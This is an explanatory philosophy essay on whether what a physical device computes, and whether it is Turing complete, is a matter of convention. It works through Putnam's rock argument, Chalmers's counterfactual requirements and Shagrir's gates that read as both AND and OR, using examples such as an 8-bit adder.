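# Whether it is a matter of convention what a physical computer computes and whether it is Turing complete

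## What do "computes", "Turing complete" and "convention" mean?

A physical computer is a material object, such as a calculator or a laptop, that carries out computations. Mathematics describes these computations abstractly, without referring to the materials or voltages of any device. To say that a machine computes a function is therefore to claim that a physical thing matches an abstract one. Philosophers call this match implementation, and they disagree about what it consists in. Some hold that the physics of a device settles what it computes, while others hold that the answer depends in part on how people choose to describe the device. A related dispute concerns Turing completeness, which is roughly the ability to compute, given the right program, anything that any computer can. People call ordinary laptops Turing complete, although the definition seems to require unlimited memory.

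Even a circuit as simple as an 8-bit adder raises these questions. It has two groups of eight input wires and one group of eight output wires, and each wire carries either a high or a low voltage. Engineers read high as 1 and low as 0, and read each group of eight digits as a binary number with place values, from left to right, of 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the inputs are 00000011 (3) and 00000101 (5), the output is 00001000 (8). If the inputs are 200 and 100, the output is 00101100 (44).

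Nothing has broken. The circuit works through the columns from right to left, as people do when adding on paper. In each column it outputs a 1 if an odd number of the incoming digits (the two inputs and any carry) are 1, and it carries a 1 to the left if at least two of them are. The number 300 takes nine binary digits, 100101100, and the circuit has no ninth wire, so it outputs the sum modulo 256, which is the remainder after division by 256. Of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, 32,896, barely more than half, have a sum of 255 or less, and for these the circuit gives the ordinary sum. For the other 32,640, the output is exactly 256 too low. Yet people call the circuit an adder, and few would say it makes 32,640 mistakes. We can describe it as an adder that runs out of digits or as a device that performs addition modulo 256 without error, and it is not obvious what measurement of the voltages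 could decide between the two descriptions.

### Functions and machines

In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. The method used to find the output is not part of the function. Addition assigns 8 to (3, 5) and 300 to (200, 100). Addition modulo 256 also assigns 8 to (3, 5), but it assigns 44 to (200, 100), so it is a different function even though the two agree on many inputs.

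Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 to make precise what a person does when calculating by fixed rules. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states, an endless tape divided into squares, and a head that scans one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines each step by listing, for every combination of state and scanned symbol, a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a two-state example that prints 0101… forever. In state 1 it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1.

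Another machine in the same entry adds two numbers. It represents a number *n* by a row of *n* + 1 ones, so that zero gets a mark too. For 3 + 4, the tape starts with four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. The machine erases the first 1, replaces the separating 0 with a 1, returns to the left end and erases one more 1. This leaves eight 1s, which represent 7. The same table, with four working states, can add any two whole numbers because the tape never runs out.

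A function is computable if some Turing machine produces its value for every input after finitely many steps. Addition is computable, and so is addition modulo 256. Every function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a machine's table can contain the whole list of answers. For addition modulo 256, that list has 65,536 lines. Only functions with infinitely many inputs can be uncomputable, and nearly all of them are, because all Turing machines can be put in a numbered list, while no list can contain all the functions on the whole numbers. The best-known uncomputable function assigns 1 to a machine and an input if the machine eventually stops on that input, and 0 if it runs forever. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that no machine computes this function. If one did, it could be used to build another machine that, given its own number as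 input, stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

A finite automaton has a fixed, finite number of states and no tape or other memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses one with two states, a NOT gate that receives its own output as its next input and so alternates between 0 and 1. The two-state printer above produces the same sequence, and the automaton can match it because the printer never returns to a square it has written and so doesn't use its tape as memory. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length if something outside it feeds in the digits column by column from the right and takes the answers away, because it then only has to keep track of whether there is a carry. It cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of arbitrary length, because the number of brackets still open may exceed the number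 of its states.

Each of these machines does one job. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which does the job of any other machine when given a description of it. To describe machines, he wrote their tables of rules as text. The printer's rule "in state 2, on a blank square, write 1, move right, go into state 1" becomes DAADDCRDA in his notation, and 311332531 when each letter is replaced by a digit. The universal machine keeps the description on one part of its tape and a record of the imitated machine's tape, state and head position on another. At each step it searches the description for the rule that fits the record, then writes out the next stage. Bédard's formula for this is *U*(⟨*i*, *x*⟩) = *T*ᵢ(*x*), which means that, given the number *i* of a machine and an input *x*, the universal machine *U* yields whatever machine number *i* yields on *x*.

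A system is Turing complete, or universal, if, given suitable input, it can carry out the computation of any Turing machine. To do this, it only needs to be able to imitate one universal machine. Bédard's list of systems with the same computational power as Turing machines includes Python, the typesetting language TeX, Minecraft and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The adder is not Turing complete, if only because it has nowhere to put a program. Bédard defines the term for systems of symbol manipulation (instruction sets, programming languages, grids of cells), not for physical objects. This matters because the rules of a language need not limit memory, but the laptop that runs it has a limited amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls modern computers universal only "for as long as they have time and memory".

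The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could find by an effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that someone with pencil and paper can follow without insight or ingenuity. Alonzo Church and Turing arrived at the thesis independently in 1936.

The Church-Turing thesis is about people working by rote, and *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against reading it as a limit on machines. The logician Robin Gandy named the claim about machines Thesis M: whatever a machine can calculate, a Turing machine can calculate. He also pointed out that Thesis M fails for some imaginary devices that obey Newton's laws and use rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* defends a more modest physical version,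 which covers only processes that a finite observer could use to obtain the values of a function. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the bolder claim that it is possible to build a universal computer able to simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. Even if all of these claims were true, it would not follow that any given laptop is Turing complete, because the thesis and Thesis M set an upper limit on what rote methods and machines can do and don't establish that a particular laptop reaches it.

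### Labelling, encoding and idealisation

Between the voltages in the adder and the statement "it adds" there are three steps, and a person could take each of them differently.

A labelling maps the physical states of a device to symbols. One labelling maps high voltage to 1, and the reversed labelling maps it to 0. Suppose someone adopts the reversed labelling for every input and output wire. A pattern of voltages that used to stand for *n* now stands for 255 − *n*, so the same circuit now takes *a* and *b* to *a* + *b* + 1, modulo 256. For example, it takes 3 and 5 to 9.

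An encoding maps abstract objects, such as numbers or programs, to strings of symbols. Rapaport (2018), in *What is a Computer?*, insists on the difference between numbers and numerals. The adder's wires hold numerals, while addition is a function of numbers. If we keep the labelling, with high as 1, but read the eight digits in two's complement, which processors use for negative numbers, the leftmost digit counts for −128 instead of 128. The string 11001000, formerly 200, is now −56. The output 44 was wrong as the sum of 200 and 100, but it is right as the sum of −56 and 100. However, 100 + 100, which used to come out correctly as 200, now comes out as −56. Theorists switch encodings freely too. The Turing machine that adds 3 and 4 works on rows of 1s, and Bédard pairs strings with numbers so that 00 stands for 4.

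An idealisation describes a system as if some limit on its memory, time or reliability were absent. The logician Stephen Kleene, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, noted that a Turing machine, unlike an actual digital computer, never errs and has an unlimited tape. Both differences matter for the adder. To say without qualification that it adds is to ignore the missing ninth wire and all the wires beyond that. The more cautious claim that it computes addition modulo 256 is also an idealisation, because chips overheat and stray particles occasionally flip a voltage. Anyone who makes this claim is treating such events as malfunctions, departures from the computation that people take the device to implement.

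Changing the labels or encoding cannot replace the idealisation about memory. Eight wires with two levels each have 256 patterns, whatever the patterns stand for, so if different numbers get different patterns, most numbers get none. Rapaport does not think the shortage of tape is very serious in a real machine, because one can always staple on another square and a computation that halts uses only finitely many. He concedes that some computations, such as an algorithm for perfect chess, might need more squares than the universe could hold. He defines a programmable computer as a "physically plausible" implementation of anything logically equivalent to a universal Turing machine, and the idealisation is contained entirely in the words "physically plausible".

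### What "a matter of convention" can mean

The phrase "a matter of convention" has several meanings. According to *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who use it agree that conventions are "up to us", in that neither human nature nor the world outside us settles them, but they disagree about what else the phrase means. What a computer computes can seem to be a matter of convention because people choose labels, encodings and idealisations.

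Sometimes the phrase means only an arbitrary choice of label, which one person could make alone. Henri Poincaré thought of geometry this way, comparing the choice of axioms for physical space to the choice of the metric system. The rule that high voltage means 1 is certainly conventional in this sense. Someone who measures a table in inches instead of centimetres gets a different number, though the table hasn't changed. It is less clear whether "*a* + *b*" and "*a* + *b* + 1" are likewise two reports of one fact about the circuit, or whether changing the labels changes which computation it performs.

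In another sense, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, a convention is a solution to a coordination problem. *Convention for One* (2026) describes the simplest case. Two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. Both choosing A is as good as both choosing B, and once they have settled on either, neither gains by switching alone. The usual example is driving on the right. Lewis's full definition adds conditions about what the parties expect and know of one another. The firm that makes an adder and the firm that makes its display face the same kind of problem. Either reading of high voltage works as long as both firms use it, but if their readings differ, the screen shows 247 for every 8.

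People can solve such problems without explicit agreement, as when David Hume's two rowers fall into a common stroke without speaking. Even one person may be enough. *Convention for One* describes a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night so that in the morning she will know she has taken her pill. She is coordinating with her later self, and a tipped bottle could equally have meant that she had not taken it. The note concedes that it has no decisive reply to someone who defines conventions as social. Either way, coordination explains why engineers use one reading of the voltages and not the other. Whether the circuit computes anything before they settle on a reading is a separate question.

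In the most demanding sense, a fact is a matter of convention if it exists only because people accept it. Money and property are the standard cases. It is a fact that a ten-pound note is worth ten pounds, but only while people accept the note. For computers, the question is whether an adder would still compute sums if nobody were left to treat its voltages as digits. John Searle answered no in 1990. He argued that hearts pump blood and leaves photosynthesise whatever anyone says about them, whereas a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only relative to an observer who treats it that way. Rapaport compares this position to a tree stump becoming a table when somebody uses it as one. Searle also argued that if being a computer depends only on such an assignment of 0s and 1s, then any object could be a computer.

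## Can any physical process be said to compute any function?

Searle's conclusion that any object could be a computer depends on how little it takes for a physical system to match an abstract machine. The least demanding view is the simple mapping account, which grew out of work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. It requires a map from the system's physical states to the machine's abstract states. It also requires that if the machine's rules lead from state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to A, it goes on to one that maps to B. Physical systems have far more states than automata do, so the map usually sends many physical states to one abstract state, as when engineers treat a range of voltages as high.

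The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the simple mapping account to a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises through *T*, *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we map *T* and *T* + 2 to 0 and the other two temperatures to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as a NOT gate does when it receives its own output as input. On this account, the rock has therefore carried out the gate's computation. If such maps are always available, we learn nothing about a device by learning that it computes something.

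### Putnam's rock

Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that such maps always exist. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) goes through the proof in detail. The proof is simple enough to carry out on a small case.

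Take a traffic light controller with three states and three rules: green leads to amber, amber to red, and red to green. If it starts at green, over six moments it goes through green, amber, red, green, amber, red. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:06. Let s₁ be the set of all the complete physical states, specified down to the last particle, that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₆. These sets must not overlap. Putnam argues that they don't, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks constantly reach the rock, so it never returns to the same complete state. Finally, call s₁ and s₄ "green", s₂ and s₅ "amber", and s₃ and s₆ "red".

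| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
| Traffic light | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |
| Countdown | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Throughout the six minutes, whenever the rock is in a "green" state it moves to an "amber" one, and the other two rules hold as well. The bottom row of the table labels the same rock states with those of a different automaton, which counts down from 2 to 0 and stays there. An automaton with three states has 27 possible sets of rules and can start in any of the three states, so by this method the rock runs all 81 combinations in the same six minutes. The method works for any other automaton too, since one can run it on paper and write its successive states under those of the rock.

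One objection is that s₁ and s₄ have nothing in common except their place in the table, whereas the voltages engineers call high all fall in a single range. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that the physical states in a group must resemble one another. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groups.

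Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) with a much less technical argument. He argued that the wall behind him was, under some description, running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same form as the program. He didn't think a stricter definition of implementation would help, since he held that symbols exist only for observers.

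### States and inputs that did not occur

Chalmers objects to how Putnam's proof uses the word "whenever", which covers only the occasions that arose between 12:00 and 12:06. He also requires that if the system *were* in a state that maps to green, however it got there, it would then enter a state that maps to amber.

The rock fails this requirement even for the changes it went through. If someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that appears nowhere in the table. The rock in the sun also fails, because in the evening *T* does not lead to *T* + 1. Putnam tried to answer this worry by arguing that a mathematically omniscient being could deduce each new state from the last. But that being would also need to know every outside influence on the rock during the following minute. Chalmers objects that this information is illegitimate, because the present state and the laws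 of nature have to determine the next state.

The rock also fails for states that never occurred. Suppose the controller has a fourth state, flashing, for use after a power cut, and that flashing leads to red. A real controller is built so that this rule holds even on days without a power cut. The table doesn't specify which states of the rock count as flashing, and if we picked some at random, we would have no reason to expect them to lead to red.

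Chalmers then found a way around his own objection. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that goes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that has many possible settings and stays at its current one. With the dial at 1, we map the clock's first six states as in the table. With the dial at 2, we map the first state to flashing and the next five to red, green, amber, red and green. Every rule of the controller now holds, including the rule for flashing, and would hold whichever of these states the rock was in. The clock has to keep running so that its sixth state has a successor too. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain a dial, since marks on a rock can serve as one, and that most of them probably contain something like a clock. So for automata without input, Putnam's result still holds almost unchanged.

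Chalmers takes this to show that automata without input are too simple to be worth implementing. Each of their states has exactly one successor, so their states form lines that end in loops. With input, the same state can have different successors. If the traffic light has a button for pedestrians, for example, it may change from green to amber when someone presses the button and stay green otherwise. The clock in the rock ticks the same way whether or not anyone presses anything, so the map fails.

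Putnam made a weaker claim for this case, that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Chalmers shows that this is nearly true as well. Suppose one device always outputs 0, while an automaton tests whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 in either case. If we add a dial to the device, and a recorder that stores every input it has received, each possible history of inputs puts the device into a different physical state. We can map that state to the one the prime tester would have reached after the same history. All the required conditionals then hold, so the device implements the prime tester, although it does nothing but store inputs and output 0. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive but accepts that he cannot avoid it for automata of this kind.

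He therefore turned to what he calls combinatorial-state automata. A state of such an automaton is a list of values, and the rules specify how each value depends on the previous values and inputs. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each item on the list, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. The adder passes this kind of test because each column has its own components, and changing one input wire changes whichever outputs and carries the rules for addition require.

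Recorders no longer help much, because if each region records only its own history, its next state can't depend on the other regions in the way the rules demand. A false implementation would need every region to record the states of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could implement a complex automaton in this way, although he admits that such a system is logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. He also suspects that the definition is too strict, because computers with virtual memory move a stored value from place to place, so no fixed region corresponds to it.

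Brown objects in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation* that these automata are too powerful to serve as a model of computation, since one of them can perform any computation in a single step. Chalmers's rules do allow each new value to depend in any way on the whole previous state. This is a good reason not to treat the formalism as a theory of algorithms. It weakens the reply to Putnam less, because that reply relies only on the requirement that separate parts depend on one another in the right way.

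Some philosophers who argue against the idea that computation produces consciousness reject the appeal to what would have happened. Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking a connection that is idle at the time could change what a conscious system experiences, and Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) replies to Chalmers on the same theme. But computation itself seems to depend on idle connections. If someone cuts the adder's carry wires while it is adding 1 and 2, the circuit is no longer an adder, even though it still outputs 3 because that sum needs no carry.

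Chalmers accepts that even a rock computes something trivial, since every system implements an automaton with a single state and most implement one with two. On his account, though, very few systems compute anything complicated. He also accepts that an observer may choose which of a system's several automata to talk about, but he denies that this choice makes the description true.

### When the map does the work

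Another reply concerns how much computation it would take to use one of Putnam's maps. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) imagines somebody trying to play chess with a waterfall. Suppose that the laws of physics send each of *n* possible initial states of the waterfall to a different final state. If we number the initial states from 1 to *n*, then for any rearrangement σ of these numbers, we can label the final states so that initial state *i* leads to final state σ(*i*). If σ encodes good chess moves, the waterfall seems to play chess.

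To play chess with a waterfall, a player would have to convert the position on the board into an initial state of the waterfall and then read a move off its final state. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any procedure for doing this would solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that does not and that needs about the same time and memory. This suggests testing any alleged computer by removing it and checking whether the encoding and decoding procedures do just as well alone.

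The rock does badly on this test. To write "amber" under s₅, we have to run the controller on paper as far as its fifth state, and by then we don't need the rock. The philosopher Jack Copeland made the related point in 1996, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that Putnam's maps can only be drawn up after the event, whereas people run a weather program because they don't yet know the result.

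The test is less useful when the map is simple. Reversing all the labels on the adder, so that high voltage means 0, takes one inverter on each of its 24 wires. Without the adder, the inverters cannot add anything, so the adder contributes to the result under the reversed labels. But it also contributes under the usual labels, and the complexity of the map gives no reason to prefer one reading. The test also excludes little when the computation is easy. An automaton with three states and no input falls into a loop within three steps, so a clock needs only a very simple map to match any of the 81 combinations. The clock therefore passes the test as an implementation of the traffic light, which may be right, since a timer is much of what a light with fixed phases needs. But it passes equally well as an implementation of the countdown.

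A map can also be easy to use because the computation was done when the map was made. With a complete table of answers for the adder's function, we could label the initial and final states of a suitable waterfall and then look up each answer instantly. But we could look up the same answers without the waterfall, so the test still gives the right result. The effort of finding a map doesn't count against the device in the same way. An engineer may need months to work out what the pins on an unmarked chip do, after which reading its outputs takes almost no effort. The chip was computing all along, so the difficulty of finding the map is no evidence that it wasn't.

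Aaronson's argument has gaps, most of which he points out himself. The claim about chess is a conjecture, and it assumes a reasonable way of describing the waterfall's states. The choice of description matters because it can make a problem trivial, as factoring would be if numbers were already written as products of primes. Complexity theory also describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows as inputs get larger. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is fixed, the problem is not strictly hard in the theory's sense. Aaronson replies that such extreme constants rarely turn up in practice, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but not a proof.

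He also explains why the map must be tightly limited. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the map may use polynomial time, then every polynomial-time problem counts as equivalent to every other, because the map can solve the problem without using the device. An equivalence between two problems is therefore substantial only if the map used to show it is too weak to solve either one.

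### Criteria proposed in 2026

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Campero, Shiller and colleagues describe a continuing debate over what makes two physical processes carry out the same algorithm, with Putnam and Searle on one side and Chalmers and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini on the other. Three papers from 2026 try to say which maps should count.

*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2026) gives a general definition of when a physical system emulates an abstract machine. An encoding φ assigns to each machine state *y* a set φ(*y*) of physical states, and sets for different machine states don't overlap. The system emulates the machine if, for every *y*, its dynamics carry every physical state in φ(*y*) into the set for the state that the machine reaches from *y* in the same time. Because this must hold for every physical state in the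 set, a map that fits only one actual history is not enough. The definition also excludes some fluid flows that other researchers have called Turing complete, because the proofs link the flow to whether a Turing machine halts but not to the machine's intermediate steps.

They also limit the time that encoding and decoding may take, so that nobody can hide the computation in either step. In the most blatant case, the encoding would put the answer into the initial state and the system would just leave it there. They usually suggest polynomial time as the limit. By Aaronson's reasoning, this is too loose for easy tasks. Long addition takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of digits, so an encoding within the limit could do the whole sum before the physical system started. The limit prevents such cheating only for computations that can't be done in polynomial time.

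The choice of decoding remains open, so Wolpert and Korbel think any claim about what a system computes depends on the map a person has chosen. They sketch a proof that a single system can perform infinitely many computations. If a physical system realises a universal Turing machine, then, restricted to the initial states that contain one particular program, it emulates the machine which that program describes, and there are infinitely many programs. This result is much more limited than Putnam's theorem and gives no reason to think that a rock runs WordStar, because it requires a system that is already universal and has infinitely many states. Choosing a different computation also means choosing different initial states, much like loading different software.

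In *Autonomous Physical Computation*, Dehghani (2026) discusses physical reservoirs, systems such as vibrating liquids whose complicated behaviour stores traces of what has happened to them. His condition for computation is Π(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(Π(*x*)), where *F* takes a physical state *x* to the next one, Π groups physical states into abstract ones, and *G* is the rule of the abstract machine. Letting the system change and then applying Π must give the same abstract state as applying Π first and then following *G*.

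Putnam's grouping satisfies this equation if we apply it only to the states the rock went through, as the table above shows. But the rock fails a further requirement, that each abstract state correspond to clearly separated physical states and that the transitions survive noise, such as a kick at 12:03.

Dehghani also requires an autonomous computer to have closure, meaning that some state inside the system must select the next operation. He applies this to a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath. Each bounce makes a wave that fades slowly, and the slope of the surface steers the droplet, so the bath stores a record of the droplet's path and the record affects where the droplet goes. Experimenters found that if they shifted the bounce by half a cycle relative to the waves, the droplet retraced its path for a while and erased its own record. The system therefore writes, stores, reads and erases,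 but it is not an autonomous computer, because the experimenters impose the shift that starts the erasing. By the same standard, the adder would not be autonomous either, but a processor would be, because a stored instruction selects its next operation.

Dehghani's conditions leave us to choose the grouping, the range of states to consider, the amount of noise the transitions must survive, and where the system ends. If we count the apparatus that shifts the bounce, and whatever decides when to use it, as part of the system, the loop may close after all.

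In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) are concerned with consciousness rather than engineering. They argue that if consciousness depends on computation, that computation should not depend on an observer. They concede that labels do depend on an observer. The same voltage curve can be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a series of share prices, and nothing in the circuit favours either reading. But once engineers have fixed which voltages count as high, whether such a voltage opens the next gate is a fact about the transistor. Ma and Kanai therefore require that a relevant computational property be specifiable without an observer's labels and survive any relabelling that preserves the structure. They also require the parts of the system to constrain one another in ways that interventions can reveal.

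These requirements exclude Putnam's rock, which has only a history of states, and any claim that a voltage is in itself a 1. Read strictly, the demand that parts constrain one another might also exclude the adder, since its outputs do not act back on its inputs. But Ma and Kanai offer these as conditions on what could matter for consciousness, not as a definition of computing. They accept that a scientist still has to choose which parts to treat as variables and which interventions to try, but they hold that experiments can show these choices to be wrong. To choose the level of detail, they look to measures based on the system's own dynamics. One candidate is effective information, which measures how much information the system's present state, when someone sets it, gives about the next state.

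Requiring a property to survive relabelling is awkward for ordinary claims about calculators. Reversing the labels on the adder preserves all of its structure but changes the function from *a* + *b* to *a* + *b* + 1. If only what survives relabelling belongs to the circuit itself, then the circuit has only a pattern of dependence among its wires that fits both functions, and to say that it adds is already to assume a choice of labels.

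## If labels must respect the mechanism, does a device compute only one function?

The stricter accounts of implementation exclude Putnam's rock, but a device that passes their tests may still compute more than one function. Even a single logic gate, a basic part of a calculator, passes the tests under two different descriptions.

### Reversing the labels

Take a gate with two input wires and one output wire, whose output is high only if both inputs are high.

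| Input voltages | Output voltage | Digits if high is 1 | Digits if high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high is 1, this is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high is 0, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Both descriptions hold for all four pairs of inputs, including any that never occur. Both use one range of voltages for each digit, and applying either one requires no calculation.

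The same reversal makes the 8-bit adder compute *a* + *b* + 1 modulo 256, because each pattern of voltages then stands for 255 minus its old number. To enter *a* and *b*, we apply the patterns that used to stand for 255 − *a* and 255 − *b*. The circuit produces the old pattern for their sum, 510 − *a* − *b*, modulo 256. Under the reversed labels, that pattern stands for 255 − (510 − *a* − *b*), or *a* + *b* − 255, which is the same as *a* + *b* + 1 modulo 256. For example, to enter 3 and 5, we apply the old patterns for 252 and 250. These add to 502, so the circuit produces the old pattern for 502 − 256 = 246, which now stands for 9.

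The extra 1 comes from the rightmost column. In every other column, the rules for the sum and the carry stay the same when we swap all the 0s and 1s. Nothing carries into the rightmost column, so it behaves as the others do when their incoming carry is low. Under the reversed labels, a low carry is a 1.

We can also reverse the labels on one wire at a time. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, describes a device with a two-position knob, a two-position switch and a pointer, which moves to one side for only one of the four combinations of knob and switch. Each part can be labelled either way round, which makes eight labellings, and each yields a different function. But each of these functions gives one output for a single combination and the opposite output for the other three. None of the labellings makes the device an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs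 1 if exactly one input is 1, and so outputs 1 for two combinations and 0 for the other two.

The adder has 24 wires and therefore 16,777,216 labellings of this kind, which yield 4,194,304 different functions. Each function comes from four labellings, because reversing the labels on the leftmost wires of any two of the three groups does not change the function.

### Regrouping the voltages

Swapping 0s and 1s in a record of the gate's digits under one labelling produces the record under the other, so it would be reasonable to dismiss the difference between the labellings as renaming. This reply does not work for a gate with three ranges of voltage that Shagrir (2022) describes in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. The table shows that gate's output for each pair of inputs.

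| | Second input high (7–10 V) | Second input middle (4–6 V) | Second input low (0–3 V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First input high** | high | middle | middle |
| **First input middle** | middle | middle | middle |
| **First input low** | middle | middle | low |

Suppose only the high range counts as 1, while middle and low count as 0. The output is then 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If middle and high count as 1 and only low counts as 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate. Both groupings put neighbouring voltages together, as ordinary engineering does.

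Here swapping symbols can't turn one record into the other. A 0 in the AND record could mean a low voltage, which is 0 in the OR record, or a middle voltage, which is 1. The groupings aren't equivalent even for another of Shagrir's gates, which is an AND gate under both. When both its inputs are in the middle range, so is its output, and this event is 0, 0 → 0 under one grouping and 1, 1 → 1 under the other.

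Whole circuits can have the same ambiguity. A circuit that adds two binary digits uses an XOR gate for the right-hand digit of the sum and an AND gate for the left-hand digit, so 1 and 1 give 10, binary for 2. Shagrir describes another three-range gate, which computes XOR if only the high range counts as 1 and OR if the middle range does too. If we build the adder from this gate and the one in the table, counting the middle range as 1 turns both into OR gates, and 1 and 1 then give 11. Shagrir argues that one can build circuits of any size this way. His claim is about circuits designed to have two readings, and he expects that most physical systems have no second reading of equal complexity.

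### Does content decide?

In Shagrir's view, implementation is objective. The three-range gate implements both AND and OR, whoever is looking. But people who ask what such a gate computes usually have one function in mind, and he argues that the content of the gate's states, or what they represent, determines which one. Suppose the gate is part of a sensor in which low voltage represents apples, and middle and high voltage both represent oranges. Then the relevant function is OR. If someone moves the sensor to surroundings where middle voltage represents apples instead, the relevant function is AND, although the circuit is the same.

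Shagrir's main evidence is how people judge whether two devices perform the same computation. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by the same function, then discovers that some of them also implement a second function. He thinks everyone would still count the sensors as computationally equivalent.

Appealing to content works well for the three-range gate but less clearly for the reversed adder. If high represents one, the circuit adds, and if high represents zero, it computes *a* + *b* + 1. Yet Shagrir also holds that changing the content does not change the computation as long as the same voltages stay grouped together. Read strictly, this means that the adder performs one computation under both labellings. Content then determines which numbers the computation is about, but adding and adding with an extra 1 count as the same computation.

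This view, which philosophers call the semantic account, also implies that a device computes nothing if its states represent nothing. Shagrir accepts this for an old vending machine that implements a three-state automaton and dispenses cans, an example he takes from the philosopher Michael Rescorla. An adder whose states represented nothing would not compute either. Shagrir allows that the states of a laptop may get their content from the people who design or use it.

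Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, also makes representation essential, but wants a test that does not depend on anyone's perspective. On his account, a device computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations and responds only to the physical property that represents. In a digital circuit this property is voltage, so changing the voltages can be computing, but painting the circuit cannot. The test helps separate computers from lifts and locks, whose states represent nothing. It does not favour either labelling of the adder, because voltage is the property that represents under both.

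### Does the wider system decide?

According to the mechanistic account, a device computes because of how its parts are organised and what they are for, whether or not they represent anything. Shagrir reports that Gualtiero Piccinini, the account's leading defender, agrees that something outside the three-range gate must determine whether it computes AND or OR. But Piccinini thinks the gate's function in a larger mechanism can determine this without any appeal to content. If the gate drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, middle and low outputs have the same effect on the arm, so the gate computes AND.

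This answer handles the reversed adder well. Suppose two counters send the adder the number of balls in each of two trays, using the ordinary patterns, and a dispenser drops the number of balls given by the output into a third tray. With 3 balls in one tray and 5 in the other, it drops 8, and renaming the voltages won't make it drop 9. But if each tray has room for 255 balls, we can still recover the other function by counting the empty places instead. The inputs are then 252 and 250, and the output is 247, which is 252 + 250 + 1 modulo 256. To justify counting balls rather than empty places, we have to say that the machine is for delivering balls.

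Shagrir raises the same kind of difficulty for the arm. The arm may turn out to move a little when the output is in the middle range. If only large movements count as movements, the gate computes AND, and if small ones count too, it computes OR. We could look beyond the arm and ask whether it reaches an apple, but a small movement may be enough to reach a small apple.

Shagrir also imagines a case in which content and movement group the device's states differently. Middle and high both represent oranges, but the arm moves only for high. We need the OR function to explain how the device sorts fruit, and he takes this to favour content. But we need AND to explain when the arm moves. The example therefore seems to show that the choice of function depends on what we want to explain, not that content always has priority.

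In an argument about consciousness, Bishop and Nasuto's *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws the broader conclusion that even under mechanistic accounts, someone must still choose how to divide up a system's states, where the system ends and how to map it to a computation. The gate and its arm illustrate all three choices. But a description that depends on such choices can still be false. Once we have chosen the voltage ranges and the wires, a voltmeter will show whether the table for AND holds, and for most devices it won't.

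### One underlying computation, or all of them?

Other philosophers avoid choosing between AND and OR by identifying the computation with something more basic. In Shagrir's account of the debate, Joe Dewhurst identifies it with the physical mechanism, which for the three-range gate means the table of voltages. Dimitri Coelho Mollo wants devices made of different materials to be able to perform the same computation, so he keeps only the pattern in the table and replaces the voltages with arbitrary letters. On both proposals, the computation is fully specified without labelling the gate AND or OR.

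The drawback, as with Ma and Kanai's requirement that a property survive relabelling, is that strictly speaking neither the adder nor any calculator computes sums.

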